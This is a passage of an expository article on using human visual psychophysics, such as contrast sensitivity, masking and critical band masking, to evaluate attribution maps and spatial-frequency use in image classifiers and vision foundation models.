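# Human visual psychophysics as a basis for evaluating explanations of machine-vision models

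## What is an attribution map, and what could human vision tell us about one?

An image classifier is a program, today usually an artificial neural network, that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each label on a fixed list. The label with the highest score is its answer. The score for "dog" is the result of millions of multiplications and additions, and the output doesn't show which parts of the picture mattered. An attribution method gives each pixel or region of the image a number for its contribution to the score. These numbers, usually displayed over the image as a heatmap, form an attribution map. *Sparks of Explainability* (Fel, 2024) defines an attribution method as a function that takes a model and an input and returns a real number for each input variable, with higher numbers for more important variables. This definition doesn't specify what "important"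 means, and attribution methods differ mainly in how they define it.

Psychophysics is the branch of experimental psychology that measures how perception depends on the physical stimulus. Its experiments establish what a person can barely see, and which parts or properties of an image a person needs to recognise what it shows. Attribution methods often produce conflicting maps for the same picture, and there is no known correct map to check them against. Because people can recognise the same objects in the same photographs as the models, some researchers use human data as a standard of comparison. Its suitability depends on the purpose of the comparison.

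### How the methods compute a map

Write $S_c(x)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $x$, and $x_i$ for the value of pixel $i$. One of the earliest methods for deep networks uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when a pixel changes a little. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, began with the simplest classifier, a weighted sum of pixel values, $S_c(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$. There the size of $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but in the close neighbourhood of any one image a weighted sum approximates it, with the partial derivatives as weights:

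$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One run of backpropagation, which applies the chain rule layer by layer and is also used to train networks, computes the derivatives for all pixels. For a colour image, Simonyan and his co-authors kept the largest of the three values at each pixel.

The gradient can miss a pixel's contribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$, then stays constant. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the input gets no credit, even though raising it from 0 to 2 increased the output from 0 to 1.

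Input times gradient multiplies the derivative by the pixel value, $x_i \cdot \partial S_c / \partial x_i$. The argument for it is that in a weighted sum, this product is exactly what pixel $i$ adds to the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out two drawbacks in *SmoothGrad*. A pixel with value 0 always gets a value of 0 in the map, so if 0 stands for black, the map of a black ball on a white background leaves out the ball. Also, because the product includes the pixel values, sharp edges in the map may come from the photograph rather than the network.

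Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and his co-authors proposed, starts from a baseline image $x'$, usually plain black. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in the pixel:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + t\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

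In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is ½, so the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the whole rise in the output. The attributions of all pixels always sum to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. But they depend on the baseline, because a pixel that already has its baseline value gets an attribution of 0. With a black baseline, the black ball again gets an attribution of 0.

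Gradient maps of photographs look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivative for one pixel along a short path between two images that a person cannot tell apart. It fluctuated sharply, although the network classified every image on the path correctly. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the gradient maps of $n$ copies of the image, each with fresh random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$:

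$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad worked well with noise of 10 to 20 percent of the image's range of pixel values, and its maps hardly changed beyond 50 noisy copies. The same method is called Noise Tunnel Saliency in work that uses Captum, an open-source library of attribution methods (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, *Captum*, 2020). SmoothGrad maps are easier to look at, but they may not be more accurate. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that the speckle that SmoothGrad reduces might accurately reflect a network that relies on scattered pixels.

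Deconvolution and guided backpropagation change the backward calculation itself. Many networks contain rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with 0. On the way back from the score to the pixels, the ordinary gradient stops at every ReLU whose input was negative on the way forward. Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, applied to trained classifiers, disregards that input and stops any backward signal that is itself negative. Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, applies both rules. For a ReLU with forward input $a$ and a signal $r$ that arrives from the layer above, the three procedures pass down these values:

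| $a$ | $r$ | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produces crisp maps, but they may have little to do with the class they are meant to explain. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that guided backpropagation produced nearly identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from a photograph of a cat and a dog.

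Occlusion needs no derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In terms of the score, the attribution of patch $i$ is the drop that follows when the square covers it:

$$O_i(x) = S_c(x) - S_c(x \text{ with patch } i \text{ covered})$$

In one photograph, of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with a square changed the network's answer to "tennis ball". The method is slow because the network must run again for each position of the square, and the map can't show detail finer than the square.

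Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, a type whose layers scan the image with small filters. The last such layer holds a set of feature maps $A^k$, coarse grids that record where in the image each filter responded. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted grids, and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

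In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had 14 × 14 cells, and software enlarged it to the size of the photograph. The map for "tiger cat" now covers the cat and not the dog, but it is too coarse to show whether the stripes mattered.

### Two meanings of "saliency"

Simonyan and his co-authors named their gradient map a "class saliency map", and many papers use "saliency map" for attribution maps of every kind. In an older sense of the word, a saliency model predicts where people will look in a picture, and researchers check its predictions against recorded eye movements. *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models* (2019) studies neural networks that make such predictions, and remarks that much less was known about how they work internally than about how image classifiers do. A gaze prediction is a network's output, whereas an attribution map is an account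 of how a network reached its output. One could compute an attribution map for a gaze-predicting network, and both the map and the prediction could then be called saliency maps.

A human importance map, which is different from both, shows how much each region of an image contributes to people's recognition of it. Researchers measure this by experiment, for instance by hiding parts of the image and counting errors.

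### A psychophysical trial

*MAPS* (Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues, 2025) used a typical trial to study object recognition. A participant saw a photograph for 100 milliseconds, then a blank grey screen for another 100. The participant then saw two pictures, one of the same kind of object as in the photograph and one of a different kind, and clicked on the match.

This is a two-alternative forced choice, in which the participant has to pick one of two answers even when unsure. If the experimenter asked "did you see a dog?", a cautious person might say no to a faint glimpse that a bolder person would report, so the data would reflect caution as well as eyesight. A forced choice largely removes that difference. It also sets a known chance level, since random guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

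One trial gives only a right or wrong answer, so to measure a limit of vision, the experimenter repeats the trial at several stimulus strengths. For example, each trial might show two grey patches side by side, one with faint stripes, and the observer must choose the striped one. The strength is the contrast of the stripes, which is the difference in brightness between the light and dark bars divided by the sum of the two brightnesses. With 100 trials at each level, an invented observer scores as follows.

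| Contrast | 0.5% | 1% | 2% | 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct out of 100 | 53 | 61 | 82 | 99 |

At the lowest contrast the observer may be guessing, because guessing between two answers on 100 trials gives an average of 50 correct, with a standard deviation of 5. Many of the 61 correct answers at 1 percent contrast are also lucky guesses. If the observer saw the stripes on a share $p$ of the trials and guessed on the rest, then $p + (1 - p)/2 = 0.61$, so $p = 0.22$.

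The curve that relates the proportion correct to the strength of the stimulus is the psychometric function. A common formula for two alternatives is

$$P(c) = 0.5 + 0.5\,\big(1 - e^{-(c/a)^b}\big)$$

where $c$ is the contrast, $a$ sets the position of the curve and $b$ its steepness. With $a$ = 2 percent and $b$ = 2 the formula reproduces the four counts. The threshold is the strength at which the curve crosses an agreed level, often 75 percent, halfway between guessing and perfection. Here that happens at $c = 2\% \times \sqrt{\ln 2}$, or about 1.7 percent. An experimenter who preferred 82 percent as the criterion would report a threshold of 2 percent from the same data, so a threshold means little without its criterion.

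The horizontal axis can show contrast, the amount of noise over the picture, or the share of the picture that remains visible. Varying the visible share connects psychophysics with attribution. Muzellec and colleagues turned attribution maps into explanation-masked images, in which only the highest-ranked pixels stay visible and grey replaces the rest. They showed these images to participants at several percentages of visible pixels and recorded how often people still recognised the object.

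### Why nobody has the answer key

The methods described above can produce eight different maps for one network and one photograph, and Muzellec and colleagues found that changing the method altered the maps more than retraining the network did. Not all of these maps can be right. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) observe in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* that the true map is unknown, and that many of the measures used in its place rest on intuition, as the attribution methods do.

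Two obvious ways to check an attribution map are both inconclusive. One is to scramble the pixels that the map ranks highest and see how far the network's score falls. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered image may look unlike any of the training images, which could lower the score by itself. The other is to draw a box around the object and measure how much of the attribution lies inside, but a network may well use the surroundings. In a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients also marked the leaf. The network may have used the leaf, or the method may have put credit in the wrong place, and we can't tell which from the map alone. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated faults in the model from faults in the method and from artefacts of altering the image, so they relied on axioms, which are conditions that any sensible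 method ought to meet.

Axioms rule out some attribution methods but can still leave more than one, as another example from Sundararajan and colleagues shows. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ rises from 0 to 1 between a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients attributes the whole increase to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller number along the whole path. The Shapley–Shubik rule, which economists devised for sharing costs, attributes half to each input. Both sets of attributions add up to 1, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective. Since the function is fully known, the disagreement here is about what "contribution" should mean. Some disagreement between methods would therefore remain even for someone who understood every weight in a network.

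Researchers have often judged attribution maps by eye because they have no known correct map to compare them with. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. Such inspection already relies on human observers to evaluate maps, though informally.

### Three uses of human observers

People can serve as a reference for the model. The experimenter gives a network and a group of participants the same images and compares their answers, which doesn't require an attribution map. Muzellec and colleagues, for instance, correlated the two sets of accuracies image by image to find out whether the images that were hard for people were also hard for the network.

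Researchers can also use human vision as a reference for the explanation. They can compare an attribution map with a human importance map of the same picture, or test whether people still recognise the object from the pixels that the attribution map ranks highest.

People also read explanations. Selvaraju and colleagues report that untrained participants could use Grad-CAM maps, sharpened with guided backpropagation, to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same label. Fel's thesis reviews tests with real users and reaches a less encouraging conclusion, that attribution maps were enough to reveal a model's biases in simple settings but helped little in complex ones. In such studies, what a person can do with the map is stronger evidence than the person's own opinion. Fresz and colleagues warn that users tend to overestimate how well they understand a model.

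Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation shows what the model used. Human alignment is the degree to which a model, or a map drawn from it, agrees with human behaviour or with human importance maps. One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a car with lettering on it. The strongest feature in the network's top convolutional layer was the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. If an attribution map marks the wheel, its faithfulness must be tested on the network, for example by covering the wheel with a grey square and measuring the change in output. Its human alignment depends on whether people also rely on the wheel to recognise the car, which only an experiment with people can establish.

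## Which spatial frequencies do people see, and which do they use?

Spatial frequency describes how finely a pattern alternates between light and dark. Vision scientists usually study it with gratings, which are parallel light and dark bars whose brightness varies as a sine wave. One light bar and one dark bar make a cycle, and the spatial frequency is the number of cycles in one degree of visual angle. A centimetre spans about one degree at 57 centimetres from the eye, so a grating with four cycles per centimetre has a frequency of 4 cycles per degree at that distance. At twice the distance, the same grating has a frequency of 8 cycles per degree.

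Any greyscale image, including a photograph, is a sum of gratings with different frequencies, orientations and contrasts. Low frequencies carry the overall structure and shape of things, and high frequencies carry edges and other local detail (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023, *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*). In a photograph of a car, the round shape of a wheel and the fine tread of its tyre occupy the same region of the image but different frequency bands.

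### Measuring the contrast sensitivity function

Contrast sensitivity is the reciprocal of the threshold contrast, so a threshold of 0.5 percent means a sensitivity of 200. The contrast sensitivity function (CSF) gives the sensitivity at each spatial frequency.

Campbell and Robson (1968), in *Application of Fourier Analysis to the Visibility of Gratings*, measured contrast sensitivity with gratings on a cathode-ray tube. The average brightness of the screen stayed constant while the grating appeared and disappeared once every two seconds. The observer looked with one eye through an artificial pupil and adjusted the contrast until the stripes were barely detectable, repeating this five or ten times for each threshold. Because the method did not use a forced choice, an observer's caution could affect the settings, though it would probably lower the whole sensitivity curve rather than change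 its shape. Campbell and Robson were the only observers, and their results were very similar.

Sensitivity was highest at 4 cycles per degree and fell on both sides. Cai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?*, attribute the fall at high frequencies mainly to the optics of the eye. They attribute the fall at low frequencies to lateral inhibition, in which neighbouring nerve cells suppress one another's responses. This inhibition makes vision less dependent on gradual changes in illumination.

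The position of the curve depends on the test conditions. When Campbell and Robson enlarged the grating from 2 to 10 degrees across, sensitivity below 3 cycles per degree rose substantially. When they dimmed the screen from 500 to 0.05 candelas per square metre, the curve moved to lower sensitivities and lower frequencies. A benchmark that cites a human CSF therefore has to specify the conditions under which it was measured.

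Campbell and Robson also asked whether thresholds for sine-wave gratings predict the visibility of other patterns. A square-wave grating, whose bars have sharp edges, is a sum of sine waves. If the grating's contrast is $m$, the first component has the same frequency as the grating and contrast $4m/\pi$. The others have three, five, seven, etc. times that frequency and a third, a fifth, a seventh, etc. of that contrast. If only the first component matters at threshold, sensitivity to the square wave should be $4/\pi$, or 1.273, times the sensitivity to a sine wave of the same frequency. One observer's ratio was 1.280, with a standard error of 0.025. The prediction failed only below about 0.8 cycles per degree, where the higher components are easier to see than the first.

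Above that frequency, a faint square-wave grating looked just like a sine-wave grating. Observers could tell the two apart when the third component reached its own threshold. At 8 cycles per degree, this required about 40 times the contrast at which the stripes first appeared. Campbell and Robson concluded that the nervous system contains separate mechanisms, each sensitive to a limited range of frequencies.

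### A formula for the curve

Ashraf, Mantiuk and colleagues (2024), in *castleCSF*, describe the effect of spatial frequency with a log-parabola, a curve that is a parabola when both axes are logarithmic:

$$s(\rho) = 10^{-(\log_{10}\rho \,-\, \log_{10}\rho_m)^2 / w}$$

Here $\rho$ is the spatial frequency, $\rho_m$ is the frequency of the peak, and $w$ is a constant that sets the width. At the peak, $s = 1$. For light–dark gratings, the model sets a fixed minimum for $s$ at frequencies below the peak, because sensitivity declines less there than it would along a symmetrical parabola.

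For illustration, the table uses round numbers instead of castleCSF's fitted constants. These are a peak sensitivity of 250 at 4 cycles per degree, $w = 0.5$ and a floor of 0.3. At 16 cycles per degree, for example, $\log_{10}(16/4) = 0.602$. Squaring this and dividing by 0.5 gives 0.725, and $10^{-0.725} = 0.19$.

| Cycles per degree | $s$ | Sensitivity | Lowest visible contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
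| 0.5 | 0.30 (floor) | 75 | 1.3% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 250 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 0.19 | 47 | 2.1% |
| 32 | 0.02 | 6 | 17% |

Even these rough constants come close to Campbell and Robson's result for square waves. They give sensitivities of 165 at 8 cycles per degree and 15.4 at 24. Since a square wave's third harmonic has a third of the contrast of its fundamental, the harmonic should become visible at about 32 times the fundamental's threshold contrast (3 × 165 / 15.4). Campbell and Robson measured about 40 times.

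The full castleCSF model adds other properties of the stimulus:

- Luminance: in dim light, sensitivity grows with the square root of the light that reaches the retina. It then levels off, and above about 1,000 candelas per square metre it declines again.
- Size: larger patterns are easier to see up to a critical area, which is smaller for fine patterns than for coarse ones.
- Eccentricity, the angle between the pattern and the point of gaze: sensitivity falls towards the edge of the visual field, and it falls faster for high frequencies.
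- Colour: sensitivity to red–green and yellow–violet gratings doesn't decline at low frequencies as it does for light–dark gratings.
- Flicker: a rapidly changing coarse pattern escapes much of the lateral inhibition, so the fall at low frequencies largely disappears.

The model combines colours by dividing the contrast of each of three components (light–dark, red–green and yellow–violet) by that component's threshold, squaring the results and adding them. The pattern is just visible when the sum is 1. A grating at 0.6 of its light–dark threshold and 0.8 of its red–green threshold is therefore just visible, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, although neither component would be visible alone.

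Ashraf and colleagues fitted the model to 18 published data sets with a single set of constants, because most experiments vary only two or three properties at a time. The model's error was 3.59 decibels, or a factor of about 1.5 in sensitivity. This is about as large as the differences between people: in most of the light–dark data sets with individual results, the standard deviation between observers was 2.5 to 3.7 decibels. The model omits the orientation of the stripes and applies to simple patterns on a uniform background.

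### Patterns that are easy to see

Photographs rarely have a uniform background, and a test pattern is harder to see on top of another pattern, the mask, that has a similar frequency and orientation. This effect is called contrast masking. For example, a faint ripple that stands out against a clear sky can disappear in foliage. A very weak mask hardly impairs detection, and can even improve it if its bars line up with those of the test pattern. Once the mask is clearly visible, the contrast needed to detect the test pattern rises with the contrast of the mask.

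Masking provides further evidence for separate mechanisms. Wilson, McFarlane and Phillips (1983) measured how high-contrast gratings raised the thresholds for 14 test patterns between 0.25 and 22 cycles per degree. The 14 resulting curves fell into a few distinct groups, whereas they should have differed gradually if every frequency had its own mechanism. A model with six mechanisms was consistent with the data.

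The CSF still helps to predict masking. Ashraf and colleagues note that masking becomes similar across frequencies when contrast is expressed in multiples of threshold. In the illustrative table, a mask of 4 percent contrast at 4 cycles per degree and a mask of 21 percent at 16 cycles per degree are both at ten times threshold, so they should interfere about equally with patterns of their own frequency.

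The CSF is a much poorer guide to how strong a visible pattern looks. In a contrast-matching experiment, an observer adjusts the contrast of one grating until it looks equal to that of another grating with a different frequency. In *Contrast constancy*, Georgeson and Sullivan (1975) found that people made these matches correctly, especially above 5 cycles per degree, despite large differences in threshold. In the table, the thresholds at 4 and 16 cycles per degree differ by a factor of five, yet with perfect constancy two gratings of 50 percent contrast at those frequencies would look equally strong. Cai and colleagues point out that constancy is useful because an object's frequencies change as a person walks towards it, and without constancy its apparent contrast would change too.

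Contrast constancy failed in Smith's *Contrast constancy revisited* when the two frequencies were too close for observers to tell apart. The matches then followed an inverted U, like the CSF. Constancy also fails in dim light. *Suprathreshold contrast matching between different luminance levels* reports that gratings on darker backgrounds needed much higher physical contrast to match a reference, especially at low frequencies or low contrasts.

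*How the window of visibility varies around polar angle* describes the CSF as a window, because people can see patterns that fall inside it. An evaluation of attribution maps could use this window to identify image detail that no human observer could have used. It would be a mistake to also weight the visible detail by the CSF, so that a pattern at 4 cycles per degree counted five times as much as one at 16, because the CSF does not describe vision above threshold. Cai and colleagues criticize earlier comparisons of networks with the human CSF for assuming that it does.

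### The frequencies people use for letters

Finding out which spatial frequencies people use requires a recognition task. Solomon and Pelli (1994), in *The visual filter mediating letter identification*, used critical band masking, a method from hearing research. The experimenter adds visual noise, a random pattern of light and dark, to a letter and restricts the noise to a band of spatial frequencies. If noise between 2 and 4 cycles per letter quadruples the contrast a person needs to name the letter, and noise above 8 cycles per letter makes no difference, the person was relying on the first band and not on the second.

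Solomon and Pelli found that people identify letters using the same filter they use to detect gratings, and that a single filter, or channel, accounted for recognition at a given letter size. The two tasks could have used different filters, since detection only requires telling a pattern from a blank, whereas identification requires choosing among many learned categories. According to Chung, Legge and Tjan (2002), in *Spatial frequency characteristics of letter identification in central and peripheral vision*, studies generally place the centre of the channel between 1 and 3 cycles per letter. They give its width as about two octaves, while Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, summarise earlier masking studies as showing one octave. A one-octave channel centred on 3 cycles per letter extends from about 2.1 to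 4.2.

Letters also contain usable information outside this channel. Oruc and Landy, in *Letter identification*, note that every frequency band helps to distinguish letters and that people are about equally efficient with each, yet masking experiments show that people use a narrow band. Kwon and Legge (2013), in *Higher-contrast requirements for recognizing low-pass–filtered letters*, report that people can still recognise 80 percent of letters after a filter removes frequencies above 0.9 cycles per letter, although the blurred letters need more contrast. A band can therefore be sufficient for recognition without being the one people normally use. Similarly, if people recognise a dog in an image masked to show only the pixels that an attribution map ranks highest, those pixels are sufficient for them, but they may rely on others when they see the whole photograph.

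The letter channel may nevertheless depend partly on the CSF. Chung, Legge and Tjan compared people with an ideal observer, a calculation that makes the best possible use of the information in a stimulus. When they added noise that was strongest at the frequencies where human sensitivity is lowest, the ideal observer reproduced the peak and width of the human channel. On this account, people favour the band where the information in the letters and their own sensitivity are most useful in combination. The argument is strongest for faint letters, because these experiments measure thresholds. Contrast constancy makes it less clear that the CSF should have the same influence for high-contrast letters.

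### Size, object and task

The number of cycles per letter in the channel changes with letter size, according to *Letter identification is not scale invariant!* (1997), which covers several fonts and alphabets, including Chinese, at sizes from 0.07 to 10 degrees. The frequency of the channel grew only as the two-thirds power of line frequency, which is the average number of lines that a ruler laid across the letter would cross, divided by the letter's size. Earlier work had suggested that the number of cycles per letter stays the same at every size, as Chung, Levi and colleagues (2002) recount in *Spatial frequency properties of letter identification in amblyopia*. Recognition would then depend only on the shape of the letter, and a person would use the same features from near and far.

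Suppose a person uses 3 cycles per degree to read a letter one degree wide, which is 3 cycles per letter. If the letter becomes eight times as wide, its line frequency falls by a factor of 8, but the channel frequency falls only by a factor of $8^{2/3} = 4$, to 0.75 cycles per degree, or 6 cycles per letter. People thus use finer features of large letters than of small ones. Kwon and Legge quote values from Najib Majaj and his co-workers of 1.7 cycles per letter at a size of 0.16 degrees and 7.7 at 16 degrees. The second value is 4.5 times the first, close to the factor of 4.6 that the rule predicts for letters a hundred times as large. Yancy, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Size-dependence of object recognition in natural scenes*, report the same power law for objects in photographs.

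The useful band also depends on the kind of object. Parish and Sperling (1991) describe earlier observations by Arthur Ginsburg, who could clearly recognise letters once they contained frequencies up to 1 or 2 cycles per letter width. He found faces easiest to recognise in a band centred on 4 cycles per face width. Ginsburg was judging his own perception, which is weaker evidence than a count of correct answers.

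People can use different spatial frequencies in the same picture depending on the question they are asked. Philippe Schyns and Aude Oliva tested this with hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one face with the high frequencies of another, so that each answer indicates which face the participant relied on. Participants tended to use the high frequencies when asked whether the face showed any expression, and the low frequencies when asked to name the expression. A human importance map for the question "is this an animal?" may therefore be the wrong reference for a network that has to distinguish breeds of dog, even for the same photograph.

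### From cycles per image to cycles per degree

Human CSFs are measured in cycles per degree, but a digital image is measured in pixels. The finest pattern an image can contain alternates single light and dark pixels, so an image 224 pixels wide, a common input size for classifiers, holds at most 112 cycles across its width. Dividing cycles per image by the angle the image spans at the eye gives cycles per degree. For an image of width $W$ at distance $d$, this angle is $\theta = 2\arctan(W/2d)$. An image 8 centimetres wide spans 8 degrees from 57 centimetres away and 4 degrees from about 115.

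| Cycles per image | Cycles per degree, image spans 8° | Cycles per degree, image spans 4° |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 3.5 | 7 |
| 112 | 14 | 28 |

Halving the angle doubles both frequencies. With the illustrative CSF above, the minimum contrast needed to see the finest pattern rises from 1.6 to 11 percent, so a viewer who steps back can stop seeing detail that was plainly visible before.

A network receives the same 224 × 224 pixel values whatever the distance to the screen, so expressing its preferred frequencies in cycles per degree, as a comparison with a human CSF requires, means assuming a viewing distance or an equivalent number of pixels per degree. Cai and colleagues assumed 60 pixels per degree, which is typical of modern monitors. They call this value arbitrary and note that another would shift the model's results along the frequency axis. At 60 pixels per degree, a 224-pixel image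 is 3.7 degrees wide, 28 cycles per image correspond to 7.5 cycles per degree, and the finest possible pattern has 30 cycles per degree.

The shift changes the position of a peak but not its width in octaves. A channel from 14 to 28 cycles per image is one octave wide at every distance, so it is safer to claim that a network's channel is wider than the human one than that it lies at higher frequencies. Using cycles per image for both people and networks removes the need for conversion, but the human results still depend on distance. By the two-thirds rule, when an image grows from 4 to 8 degrees, the band that people use moves up by a factor of $2^{1/3}$, or 1.26, in cycles per image. Subramanian and colleagues recruited their participants online and report frequencies in cycles per image, so it is unclear where those frequencies would fall on a human CSF.

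## Do vision networks rely on the same spatial frequencies as people?

Testing a network's contrast sensitivity requires a way to turn its internal numbers into an answer. In *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023) applied the two-alternative forced choice from human psychophysics to 240 networks already trained on several tasks. The documentation of their code, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, describes two steps. The first leaves the network's weights unchanged and trains a linear classifier, a set of weighted sums, to judge contrast from one layer's output. The second measures the contrast sensitivity function (CSF) of the network and classifier together, separately for light–dark, red–green and yellow–blue patterns.

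The added classifier can be very small. In one example from a later software package, also on Ecosyste.ms, the chosen layer has 64 feature maps, and the program averages each down to 2 × 2 cells. This gives 256 numbers per image, or 512 per pair, which the classifier converts into two scores, one for each possible answer.

Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, cite the resulting curves as evidence that networks have contrast sensitivity functions (CSFs) similar to those of people with unlimited viewing time. Cai and colleagues object that training a classifier to compare contrast introduces a bias. The classifier could learn to amplify a faint signal that the network's later layers ignore. The curve would then show how much contrast information a weighted sum can extract from the layer the classifier reads, which may differ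 from what the network uses to classify a photograph.

### Contrast tests without a trained classifier

Cai and colleagues avoided extra training by measuring how far apart a network's outputs are for two images. They tested the image encoders of foundation models, which are large networks that developers train on broad collections of data and reuse for many tasks. One image in each pair was a reference, such as a uniform grey field, and the other added a test pattern, such as a patch of faint stripes. If $F_T$ and $F_R$ are the encoder's outputs for the test and reference images, each written as one long list of numbers, the difference is

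$$S = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{F_T \cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}\right)$$

$S$ is the angle between the two lists as a fraction of 180 degrees. In a simple case with no encoder, the lists contain the brightness of each pixel. For a grating of contrast $c$ and a uniform field of the same average brightness, the tangent of the angle is then $c/\sqrt{2}$. A contrast of 10 percent gives an angle of 4 degrees, so $S = 0.022$, whatever the spatial frequency.

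If an encoder detects patterns as people do, $S$ should increase as contrast passes through the human threshold and should have the same value at threshold for every frequency. Cai and colleagues tested 20 frequencies, each at 10 contrasts between half and twice the human threshold predicted by castleCSF. Their score is the rank correlation, over all 200 combinations, between $S$ and contrast, expressed as a multiple of the threshold. A perfect match scores 1. They scored contrast masking the same way against published human thresholds. For contrast constancy, they calculated the error in the model's contrast matches, so lower is better.

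They ran nine tests and report results for 43 encoders and two reference points: raw pixels without an encoder, and ColorVideoVDP, an image-quality measure based on models of human vision. The table shows five of the tests.

| Test | Raw pixels | Best encoder | Worst encoder | ColorVideoVDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting light–dark stripes | 0.47 | 0.59 (OpenCLIP ViT-L) | 0.25 (Stable Diffusion XL) | 0.55 |
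| Detection in dim and bright light | 0.42 | 0.63 (MAE ViT-H) | 0.11 (OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-XXL) | 0.90 |
| Masking by a grating | 0.51 | 0.95 (DINOv2 ViT-B) | 0.35 (OpenCLIP ConvNeXt-B) | 0.74 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.98 (DINOv2 ViT-L) | 0.38 (SAM ViT-L) | 0.76 |
| Constancy (error) | 0.27 | 0.26 (DINOv2 ViT-L) | 0.72 (OpenCLIP ResNet-50) | 0.26 |

Raw pixels have no preferred frequency, so a flat sensitivity curve scores roughly 0.47 in the first test. Only 9 of the 43 encoders did better. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, and the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion were most sensitive to intermediate frequencies, as people are, but Stable Diffusion's encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, responded irregularly from one frequency to the next. Its best variant still has the highest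 score for light–dark stripes, but other variants are among the worst in the table, so a result for one variant may not hold for the whole family.

The masking results are much closer to human data. The best DINOv2 variants surpassed raw pixels and ColorVideoVDP by a wide margin. Cai and colleagues conjecture that networks have more opportunity to learn masking than detection because training photographs contain many patterns on top of other patterns and few barely visible ones on plain backgrounds. They acknowledge that their method can't identify causes.

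Good contrast constancy is weaker evidence that an encoder resembles people. Raw pixels have it automatically, because a grating of 50 percent contrast has the same range of pixel values at every frequency. Their error was almost as low as the best encoder's, so an encoder could do well in this test merely by not distorting contrast.

Cai and colleagues tried other measures of distance and chose the angle because it agreed best with the human data, which may have made the models look somewhat more human than another measure would. Their paper describes the alignment scores as apparently unrelated to performance on higher-level tasks, but its supplement reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.8 in absolute value between classification performance and the masking and constancy scores of three model families.

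### Critical band masking with photographs

Subramanian and colleagues tested which frequencies an encoder needs to recognise objects, which its response to stripes doesn't establish. They adapted critical band masking, a method earlier researchers had used with letters, to photographs. They took 1,100 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and sorted them into 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. They removed the colour, reduced the contrast to 20 percent and added noise in one of seven frequency bands. Each band was one octave wide, with centres from 1.75 to 112 cycles per image. The noise had four strengths, with standard deviations from 0.02 to 0.16 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. With the noise-free images, this made 29 conditions.

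Fourteen people took part online and chose one of 16 categories for each picture, with no time limit. The 76 networks received the same pictures, and the category with the highest probability was taken as their answer. For people and networks alike, the threshold in each band was the noise strength at which accuracy fell to 50 percent. Guessing among 16 categories is right about 6 percent of the time, so an observer at threshold still recognised many of the pictures.

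Subramanian and colleagues converted the thresholds to whole numbers. A band scored 4 if the weakest noise was enough to bring accuracy down to 50 percent, 3, 2 or 1 if this took noise of 0.04, 0.08 or 0.16, and 0 if even the strongest noise was not enough. They then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the seven scores:

$$f(x) = A\,e^{-(x-\mu)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $x$ is the number of the band, from 0 for 1.75 cycles per image to 6 for 112. The curve has height $A$ at its centre $\mu$, and $\sigma$ sets its width. It falls to half its height where $(x-\mu)^2 = \sigma^2 \ln 4$, so the full width at half height is

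$$\text{bandwidth} = 2\sigma\sqrt{\ln 4} \approx 2.35\,\sigma$$

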